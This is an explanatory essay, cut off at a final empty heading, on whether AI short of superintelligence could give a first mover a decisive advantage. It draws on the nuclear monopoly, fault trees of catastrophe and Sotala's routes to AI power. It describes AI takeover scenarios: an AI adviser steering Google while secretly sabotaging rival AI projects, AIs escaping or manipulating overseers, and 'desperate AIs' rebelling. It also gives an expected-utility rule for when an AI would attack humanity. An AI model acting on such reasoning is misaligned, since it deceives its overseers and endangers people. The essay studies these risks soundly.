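# Can a first mover gain decisive advantage with AI short of superintelligence?

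## Human-level AI, superintelligence and decisive advantage defined

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over all rivals large enough to enable complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he considered whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human could gain such an advantage. The idea has since spread from philosophy into policy and is now common in arguments about competition in artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. In those arguments, the first mover is the developer, company or state that first reaches a given level of AI capability.

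The usual argument has two steps. First, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Superintelligence then gives whoever has it dominance over everyone who lacks it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to predict AI that could do any remote job by about 2027. He expected such AI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would then create a military lead by accelerating every branch of science and technology. A heading in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* states the second step, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive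 military advantage".

An intelligence explosion connects the two steps. It is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small initial lead could widen very quickly once one group automates AI research.

It is less clear that dominance requires superintelligence. The definition of a DSA describes an outcome and does not specify how intelligent the AI must be. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, coins the term "DSA-AI" for any AI that would give a present-day superpower a decisive advantage, and leaves aside what building one would take. A DSA-AI might be a superintelligence or something much less capable.

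### Between human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI can do roughly the range of cognitive work that a capable person can. It is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though writers use that label for several different thresholds, such as Aschenbrenner's test of automating remote jobs.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The forms differ in what they can do directly, but Bostrom thought they could all do the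 same things indirectly, since any of them could eventually build the others.

Neither speed superintelligence nor collective superintelligence requires a single mind cleverer than a person's. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines the latter as a system whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If a company ran a hundred thousand copies of a human-level AI, each at many times human speed, the copies together might meet that definition. The difference between a workforce of human-level AIs and a collective superintelligence is one of degree, and some disagreements over whether superintelligence is necessary for decisive advantage are about where to draw the line between them.

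Adding copies also has a different effect from adding speed. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below her summary, the commenter PhilGoetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, a thousandfold increase in researchers would probably bring much less than a thousandfold increase in results.

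There is now plenty of evidence that ability also varies by domain. AI now contributes to work on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper from researchers at Google, mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers. It also documents how models of that generation fail at tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

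The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question using only pen and paper. They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all sixteen attempts at a group, four at each variant, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped a lot on symbolic tasks but very little on vision. Cutting one Gemini model's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and 3 in vision.

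This does not show that the models are still below human level. People given one try at the original questions got 90.8% right, which is worse than the best models did on the full set, and they did not have to answer correctly sixteen times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. The more telling result is that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 types of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks.

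Other tests have also found that models are weak at visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent failures on a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on a set of visual puzzles. The best model solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96.1%. Those models are already out of date, and such scores can change quickly. On the vision part of Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was fully consistent on about 31% of question groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 62%.

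A model can be far better than the best humans in one field and worse than a child in another, so "human-level" is not a single point that a system passes on its way to "superintelligent". A first mover might have a superhuman ability that matters a great deal while its system still fails any reasonable test of general intelligence. But unreliability can limit the advantage this gives. If each step of a plan succeeds 98% of the time, a hundred-step plan has about a 13% chance of running without an error, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them. A military campaign has many more steps, although it also has people checking them.

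### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom, as Mateusz quotes him, defines a decisive advantage as "technological and other advantages" great enough to let their holder dominate the whole world.

Domination depends on how an actor's technology compares with its rivals', so no fixed level of technology guarantees it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. IAPS argues that the United States could not become supreme just by crossing some threshold of superintelligence a week before China, because the size of its lead matters, and China would probably remain a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good. Human-level AI could therefore be decisive if rivals had nothing comparable, and even superintelligence might not be enough against a rival close behind.

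The definition also includes "other advantages". In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better weapons defeated states of millions. One reader offered it as a model case of DSA. Others replied that the Spaniards had advantages besides technology. They had brought diseases to which they were immune, taken rulers hostage, and gathered large numbers of local allies who hoped to gain from the fall of the old order. Armed forces with AI also depend on more than the technology. In Pruet, Makanju and colleagues' *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig compares an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut", and says that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed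 forces absorb it.

A lead also has to last until its holder has used it. Ruling a rival indefinitely requires more than the ability to destroy it. According to the Forum's entry, domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

Mateusz thinks the bar for decisive advantage is very high. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States fought with limited aims and under political limits on how much killing it would accept, and no industrial state has had much reason to subdue North Sentinel, as Mateusz partly concedes. His standard is the power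 to impose one's values at an "acceptable moral cost", which is stricter than Bostrom's definition, and a ruthless actor would need less power than that.

Some analysts use lower thresholds. Kaj Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten a catastrophe of ten million or more deaths. The think tank RAND defines a "decisive economic advantage" as an early economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up.

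It also matters who holds the advantage. People who hope to dominate through an AI need it to obey them, and they need to keep others from taking it over. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes judging each route to dominance partly by how long somebody would have to control the system, for example whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours or the leaders of a military coup in a few days. If the AI itself holds the advantage, neither condition applies, and no particular country has to come out ahead. Mateusz observes that an AI might be able to take over or wreck human civilisation without being useful for reliably shifting the balance between states. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Grace's post, suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end, in which case the developer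 would have been the first mover and still lost.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet developed. Human scientists created it, so the episode is a fair test of whether a single technology can give a decisive advantage without superhuman intelligence.

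The nuclear monopoly gave the United States influence that AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) calls "unparalleled", but it did not make other states obey. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international agency if the permanent members of the UN Security Council gave up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, says the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote him. A state that could dictate terms to the world should have been able to get that treaty signed.

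The alternative was a preventive attack, which the mathematician John von Neumann wanted and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, assumes that America could have struck and "automatically" won. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounted to a DSA and that a two-year lead would not have, and he asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

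Several things limited what the United States could have done to the Soviet Union with its early atomic bombs. The bombs had yields of around 20 kilotons, and slow propeller-driven bombers had to carry them past Soviet fighters. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at sites that American intelligence had not found. The Soviet army could have answered an attack on Moscow by overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union had also already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

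The numbers mostly support the critics. According to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the country had 6 strategic warheads in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. One of Christiano's critics cites a lower figure for 1948, barely a dozen, most of them unusable. In May 1949 a committee under Air Force Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon delivered *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the first systematic American estimate of what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The *Harmon Report*, as it is known, considered strikes on 70 cities with 28 million inhabitants and estimated up to 2.7 million dead and 4 million other casualties, with severe damage to the oil industry. It concluded that the offensive would not by itself "bring about capitulation".

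That is about the best evidence available, since it comes from officers who were well placed to know what the bombers could do, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. One defender of the DSA view in the discussion of Christiano's post argued that the stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to build for conquest. If wartime production had continued after 1945, with air superiority campaigns to clear the way, a few successful missions against capitals and centres of war production might have forced a surrender. This is plausible but untestable. If it is right, the United States lacked the capability because it lacked the will.

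American leaders also did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that when American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test, some senior officials at first refused to believe that the monopoly was over. A government is unlikely to rush to use an advantage that it expects to keep for fifteen years, even if it will lose it in four.

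The United States probably never held a DSA in those years. It had a lead that it might have turned into one by deciding early and spending heavily, though enormous numbers of people would have died. It did not want to do this, and it did not know clearly how long it had. A technology well short of superintelligence got one country that far, which gives some support to the idea that the second step of the standard argument can hold without the first. But having the weapon was still far from being able to dominate with it. One reader objected to the whole analogy because bombs are slow to manufacture and software is trivial to copy. That is true of the code, but every running copy still needs a computer.

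Bostrom was interested in America's willingness to act on its lead. Dialogue Review reports his reasons for thinking that an AI in America's position would have held back less. States are reluctant to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, coalitions worry about splitting, and leaders fear the moral and political consequences of mass killing. An AI that acted as a single agent and cared only about the expected result might not be held back by any of these concerns, so it could act on a smaller lead than a government would need.

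### Strategic skill as the threshold

The most direct proposal for a yardstick other than general intelligence is a LessWrong post by the user benwr, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. It sets the threshold for danger at "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post likens the skills involved to those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading people, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting as things change.

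An agent of this kind could be hopeless at many other tasks. In benwr's example, the system need not be able to physically solve a Rubik's Cube, because it can pay or persuade a person to do so. It could likewise hire somebody to count the coffee mugs. AI agents would then become an existential danger no earlier than they reached strategically human level, and probably soon after, whether or not anyone had built AGI by then. The post also allows for the reverse case, in which an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory might produce systems that were brilliant at AI research but poor at handling people, since they would have had little live contact to learn from. However, benwr does not find it plausible that this would hold them back for good.

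Readers raised two objections. The first was that people who use AI tools become better strategists themselves, so an agent might never overtake them even as AI grows very powerful. Benwr accepted that this was possible in principle but doubted that it would protect people, because an AI could adopt most of the methods that improve human strategy. The second was that an agent with excellent strategic ability threatens nobody if it runs on a laptop and has no money. Benwr replied that the definition already covers this, since it refers to action in an actual situation, and such an agent cannot act on the scale of a great power.

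That reply saves the definition but makes it less informative. If an agent counts as strategically superhuman only once it has the means to outdo the most capable groups of humans, the claim that such agents are dangerous is close to a tautology. The proposal is more useful if it separates skill from resources, because one can then measure the skill and ask how much money, computing power or political backing an agent with that skill would need to gain a decisive advantage. The commenter who brought up the laptop thought that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage", which is far less than ruling the world.

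Part of the skill no longer looks remote. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had begun to forecast world events about as accurately as experts, and they listed superhuman strategy and negotiation among the open technical questions that bear on "the possibility of decisive advantage" between states. But forecasting is only one component, and benwr's threshold requires a broad set of abilities in a single agent. A first mover that already has an army and a treasury might need only one crucial AI capability, such as cyberwarfare.

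## How disjunctive scenario analysis treats AI short of superintelligence

The usual argument for a decisive advantage is a series of steps that includes superintelligence, and a critic who refutes one step can dismiss the whole argument. Disjunctive analysis tries to answer such critics by mapping several routes to the same outcome, any one of which would be enough. Researchers first applied it to AI to study how a catastrophe might happen, rather than how a developer might come to dominate its rivals. But some of the routes they mapped don't require superintelligence, and the method offers a way to examine how much those routes add to the case for a decisive advantage.

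Analysts often draw the routes as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down through the things that could combine to cause it. Everything beneath an AND gate has to happen for the event above it to occur, while an OR gate needs only one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A fault tree for an AI catastrophe is much more speculative than one for a reactor, because engineers know a reactor's parts and most of the ways they can fail, and nobody has such a list for AI.

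### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents one of the first fault trees for AI catastrophe, called ASI-PATH. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree has an AND gate at the top, so a catastrophe requires both that an AI takes off and becomes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over humanity, and that its actions are unsafe.

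The first half requires that superintelligence can be reached through self-improvement, that somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process, and that containment fails. The second half requires that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, and that nothing deters it from acting. If any of these six conditions is missing, this kind of catastrophe does not happen.

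Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but requiring several conditions to hold together tends to produce low ones. Six independent conditions with a 70% chance each have about a 12% chance of all holding. Lowering just one of them to 10% brings the total below 2%. Carlsmith (2021) later made a similar conjunctive argument with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

Lower down, the tree has OR gates, which allow for alternatives. For example, the seed AI might be an emulation of a human brain or a novel design. One of the novel designs is a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research. A narrow system can therefore start the process in ASI-PATH, but the tree has no branch on which an AI short of superintelligence gains a DSA. Barrett and Baum left such cases out deliberately. They accept that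 other AI scenarios could do great harm, but thought the superintelligence scenario had drawn enough attention from scholars and the public to deserve its own treatment.

It can be hard to tell whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they say the AI gains a DSA if it takes off "and" nothing contains it. If each safeguard independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 75% under the first reading and 25% under the second. They marked the gate "AND/OR?" for some safety measures because they did not know which was right.

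### Sotala's additional routes

Kaj Sotala set out to add more routes to the tree, mainly in his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). He divides the case for AI risk into two claims. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to do serious damage, and the value claim is that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. Sotala adds routes only to the capability claim and refers readers to Barrett and Baum for the value claim. The AND gate at the top of the tree therefore remains, and a catastrophe still requires an AI that acts on conflicting values, however many routes he adds.

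ASI-PATH had one way to satisfy the capability claim, and the chapter has four.

| Route | How AI gains power | Advantage, according to the chapter's headings | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual takeoff | One AI outgrows humanity through more copies, faster hardware or better design | Decisive | Usually |
| Collective takeoff | Many AIs trade and share insights with one another faster than with people | Decisive | Not in any single AI |
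| Gradual transfer of power | Firms and governments hand over tasks until AIs run much of society | Decisive or major | No |
| Crucial capabilities | An AI's offensive ability in some key domain overcomes existing defences | Major | No |

Even the first route does not always need an AI smarter than people. In one version, a hardware overhang, computers have become much more powerful than existing AI software can exploit. Someone then finds a better algorithm and can suddenly run thousands or millions of copies of an AI. The copies might not amount to a superintelligence, but Sotala thinks their number alone would allow coordinated operations on a massive scale. In a blog post under the name xuenay (2016), he suggested that AIs with shared goals might coordinate with superhuman ability without being individually superintelligent.

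The idea of a collective takeoff draws on Magnus Vinding, Robin Hanson and J Storrs Hall, who argue that most of what looks like individual intelligence depends on the resources of a whole society. In Hall's version, an AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade. The AIs could take over collectively even if no single one could.

Unlike the other scenarios, gradual transfer can happen without a first mover. Many organisations automate for ordinary commercial reasons, people end up depending on systems they no longer direct, and humanity might lose its position without any company or country having won. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway, and notes that it is hard to prevent at the source because people want capable AI.

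### Why Sotala adds a lower threshold

The table's third column has two levels because Sotala thinks DSA is too demanding a test for a catastrophe. He describes an AI that destroys most of human civilisation and is itself destroyed in the process. This AI causes a catastrophe but never achieves dominance, so it has no DSA by Bostrom's definition. Sotala's lower threshold, the major strategic advantage (MSA), therefore requires only the power to threaten a catastrophe of ten million or more deaths.

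Sotala also has practical reasons for considering AIs that fall short of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Much of the safety literature had concentrated on AIs with a DSA, which he considers a sensible conservative assumption, since people who could handle that kind of AI could probably handle a weaker one. But if a DSA turns out to be extremely unlikely, much of that work looks irrelevant. Some defences might also prevent a DSA without preventing a major strategic advantage (MSA). And a disaster that killed tens of millions of people, though far short of extinction, could weaken governments and other institutions so much that the next uncontrolled AI did much more harm.

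Sotala concludes that an AI is much more likely to gain a major strategic advantage (MSA) than a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Part of this follows from the definitions, because an AI able to rule the world could presumably also kill ten million people, the threshold for an MSA. He gives no figures for how much more likely an MSA is, so that remains a matter of judgement.

However, an MSA is a poor measure of what a first mover could achieve. The United States and Russia both have one already, and neither rules the world. Sotala notes that their nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity, and he thinks this has not happened because of the values of the people in charge. The power to do enormous damage can support threats, but these work much less well against somebody who can make the same threats back.

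### Crucial capabilities

The fourth route matters most for whether superintelligence is necessary. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala says people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the cognitive abilities needed to take over the world. He then considers an AI with those abilities "and only those". Such an AI might be unimpressive in most fields, and people watching for a superintelligence could miss it.

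This also lets Sotala answer the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call an AI more or less intelligent than people in general. He replies that an AI does not need to be superhuman in every dimension, "just the ones we care about". His answer looks better now than when he wrote it, because current models are superb at some mathematics but erratic at reading pictures.

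The chapter does not give a complete list of the crucial capabilities. It discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and its summary table adds "something else". One capability may help an AI gain another. An AI good at manipulation could recruit people with the skills it lacked, and one good at breaking into computers could find material for blackmail.

How capable the AI has to be depends on the defences it faces. Sotala gives the example of biological weapons, where the dangerous level of offensive ability depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Similarly, a software attack that would have succeeded last year may fail after everybody has installed a patch. A first mover could therefore lose a crucial capability because defences improved, even if no rival built a better AI. Analysts can skip this problem for superintelligence by assuming that it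 is more or less omnipotent, but for anything weaker they have to study actual hospitals, power grids and armies.

Benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that, in risk models generally, benchmarks are useful for showing that a capability exists but much less useful for showing how likely or how harmful its use would be. They also criticise most risk models for setting a typical attack against a fixed defence, when in reality attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other.

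Sotala argues that catastrophic damage probably does not require superhuman ability. A person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear arsenal could start a world war, and the Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. These examples support his point, but they show what large states can do with weapons that took years and a great deal of money to build. His cyber examples are much smaller. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected over 230,000 computers and disrupted health services, and malware once cut power to about half the homes in a Ukrainian region of 1.3 million people. When he wrote, he knew of no cyberattack that had directly contributed to a death, so these cases fall far short of ten million deaths and even further short of world domination.

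### A company that comes to dominate the world

The chapter is inconsistent about whether crucial capabilities can lead to a DSA or only to an MSA. The heading of the section on them presents them as a route to an MSA, but the overview of the four routes and the conclusion say they can lead to either. One of the four example scenarios also combines crucial capabilities with a DSA.

Most likely, Sotala has two kinds of ability in mind. The ones he examines in detail are mostly means of destruction, so they would naturally lead to a major advantage. An ability to plan, persuade or sabotage could also bring lasting control, particularly if its user already had a powerful organisation. If this reading is right, the most important capability on his list is "something else", which he doesn't describe.

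The scenario with the decisive advantage, "Is humanity feeling lucky?", is the closest Sotala comes to describing a developer that dominates the world without superintelligence. Google starts basing product and strategy decisions on an AI's advice. The advice is good, and the company becomes even more powerful. The AI nudges Google towards increasingly questionable steps, and by then nobody is strong enough to stop the company. Meanwhile, the AI has written code that people can't easily understand, which detects and quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Google becomes the world's dominant power. Sotala mentions that Max Tegmark opened a 2017 book with a variant in which the AI does take off rapidly.

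The early part of this is easy to believe. Sotala calls the AI "confined but effectively in control" and describes how this might happen in a company where the AI has always given good advice and employees fear losing their jobs if they ignore it. Officials already follow rules to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result. Soldiers who trust a robot to point out enemy snipers are arguably taking orders from it.

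The later part is much weaker. The sabotage would have to work against every serious competitor, including secret government projects in other countries, and go unnoticed until it was too late to stop. More importantly, Google has no army, and it depends on courts, electricity companies and governments that could arrest its directors. Sotala covers the step from very rich company to world power in about a sentence, although this step most needs explaining.

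It is also debatable whether the AI in the story falls short of superintelligence. An adviser that can outmanoeuvre every government is well past benwr's proposed "strategically superhuman" threshold, and would come close to many people's idea of a superintelligence even if it is mediocre at chemistry or poetry.

It is also unclear whether Google has won. If the AI really is in control, the directors may be figureheads who would find this out only when they wanted something the AI did not. The ambiguity arises because the chapter is mostly about what an AI would be able and willing to do. Sotala says little about how developers would act strategically, apart from brief remarks on what might keep one project ahead, such as scarce hardware or a secret breakthrough.

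A scenario in which a developer sets out to dominate its rivals would need a different tree. One section of Sotala's analysis covers how an AI becomes free to act, whether by escaping, being deliberately released, or gaining influence over the people nominally in charge. That section can be left out when a developer is using its own AI. The value claim would also have to be false in one respect, because the AI must do what the developer wants. The tree would add conditions that an AI acting alone might not face, such as the loyalty of the developer's staff.

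Eric Drexler thinks this human-led version would become possible first. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes him as finding it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI without first having AI that could be decisive in the hands of "ingenious, well-resourced human actors". If he is right, a tree that covers only the AI's plans omits the earlier danger.

### When an AI would attack

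An AI that is certain to win has little reason to cooperate with people whose goals it does not share. One that might lose has a harder choice, and for this Sotala takes a simple rule from Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. A rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

Here P is the probability that the attack succeeds, and EU is expected utility, or how good an outcome is on average by the AI's own standards.

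Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure −50 and cooperation 10. The left side is then 100P − 50(1 − P), or 150P − 50. This exceeds 10 when P is greater than 0.4, so the AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If people could lower the value of failure to −200, the threshold would rise to 70%.

Now suppose that another AI is likely to win first if this one waits. The value of cooperation might then fall from 10 to −20. The condition becomes 150P − 50 > −20, so P needs only to be greater than 0.2. The AI will now gamble on half the chance of success it required before, even though it is no more capable.

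Sotala also describes a scenario called "The wars of the desperate AIs", in which many groups build AIs that are not very capable and do not share human values. Each AI suspects that another will soon be stronger, so it rebels while it still has some chance, whereas a strong AI with no rivals might have waited. Several of the AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

An AI could also aim for less than world domination. Sotala thinks that an AI with only a major strategic advantage (MSA) might use threats or extortion to get more resources, especially if nobody could trace it, if it had allies who would protect it, or if it ran an organisation that people could not attack without hurting themselves. His table of factors for and against attack lists "irrationality" in both columns, which suggests that the rule for when an AI would attack has limited predictive power.

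Shulman had used the same reasoning to reach a more reassuring conclusion. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and so is less inclined to try. He suggested building AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what they would gain by cooperating and by winning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* develops this idea by recommending that AIs be made risk-averse in a way that leads them to value a huge prize hardly more than a modest payment. Such an AI would cooperate whenever payment seemed likelier than victory. In the example above, cutting the value of success from 100 to 12 raises the threshold from 40% to about 97%. The approach would work best on AIs of intermediate power, and Forethought accepts that it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

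*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an AI that people might shut down. The threshold depends partly on how much the AI discounts the future and how likely the shutdown is.

The inequality also applies to human actors. A government that expects a rival to dominate it is comparing a gamble with a bad alternative, while American planners who expected their nuclear monopoly to last for ten or twenty years had good reason to place a high value on waiting. But the inequality compares attacking now with not attacking at all. Most real actors can also prepare for another year and then decide, and whether that helps depends on whether they are gaining on their rivals or falling behind.

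### The charge of burdensome detail

One objection to stories like the one about Google is that they contain too many specifics to be likely. Under the conjunction rule of probability, A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, but people often judge otherwise. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) warned that adding detail to a story about the future makes it more convincing but less probable. He cited a 1981 experiment in which 68% of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

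Sotala agrees with the critics about any single scenario, but replies that the case for concern never rested on one. If several routes lead to disaster, refuting one leaves the others. For the same reason, Sotala adds in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, it is "not enough to simply block one of the pathways". Richard, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, defended detailed stories on related grounds, arguing that their writers usually mean that something like this will happen, and that the details help readers who find abstractions hard to follow.

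This reply works for details that can change without affecting the outcome. Google, for example, could be a different company in a different business. But the reply doesn't work for the claim that governments are unable to intervene, because without that claim there is no world domination. If ten stories all depend on passive governments, a critic can refute all ten by refuting that one assumption.

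### Adding up the routes

Three routes to catastrophe with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5% can give a total probability anywhere from 10% to 25%, depending on how the routes are related. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance of at least one, more than twice the probability of any single route. If the second and third happen only when the first does, they add nothing and the total is 10%. If no two can happen together, the total is 25%.

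Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Measuring these connections quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five.

Correlation can raise or lower the risk. If a plan needs two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 25% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent and a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. If the two are instead alternative routes with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. General progress in AI probably correlates both the steps within a route and the routes with each other. A critic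 who multiplied the steps' probabilities as if they were independent would then underestimate the chance that a complicated route works, and an advocate who combined many routes the same way would overestimate the chance that at least one does.

Long lists of scenarios can also inflate risk estimates. Sotala's summary table has two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways of gaining autonomy, and a choice between one AI and several, which makes 324 combinations. An analyst who gave each a probability of 0.1% and added them up would get 32% without any new evidence. Sotala avoids this because he gives no probabilities, and he says that some of his routes feed into others and that each needs its own assessment. Other lists are longer. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues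 note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries.

Incomplete lists cause the opposite error, making the risk look too low. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many existing methods may give only lower bounds, because they model a few scenarios out of a very large number. The length of a list doesn't show which error is larger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking for both alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before making claims about the overall risk. A shared vulnerability leaves several routes open if nobody fixes it, but one good defence might close them all at once. This qualifies Sotala's advice that people have to deal with every pathway.

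Even a reliable total probability of catastrophe would not be the probability that a first mover wins with AI short of superintelligence. To get that, one would have to exclude the routes that end in destruction without control and those that require superintelligence. Of Sotala's four example scenarios, only the one with Google and its adviser remains. The classic takeover relies on an intelligence explosion, and he gives the gradual takeover and the desperate AIs only a major advantage, not a decisive one.

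## Whether limited military capabilities could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

Anyone who wants to dominate the world has to deal with nuclear-armed states. These states rely on a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished a balance of terror in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which "both sides have the capacity no matter who strikes first". If both can retaliate, neither has much to gain from starting a war.

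A first mover today would face a harder task than the United States did during its nuclear monopoly, because Russia and China keep nuclear weapons in silos, on submarines and on truck-mounted launchers.

A rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons also limits what a stronger state can demand without fighting. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. A country whose AI multiplied its wealth or its conventional forces could likewise find itself unable to make a nuclear-armed rival give way on such issues.

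An AI capability can be decisive against a nuclear power only if it removes the threat of retaliation or makes the rival's leaders unwilling to retaliate. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways of removing the threat. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive.

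### What a decisive military advantage requires

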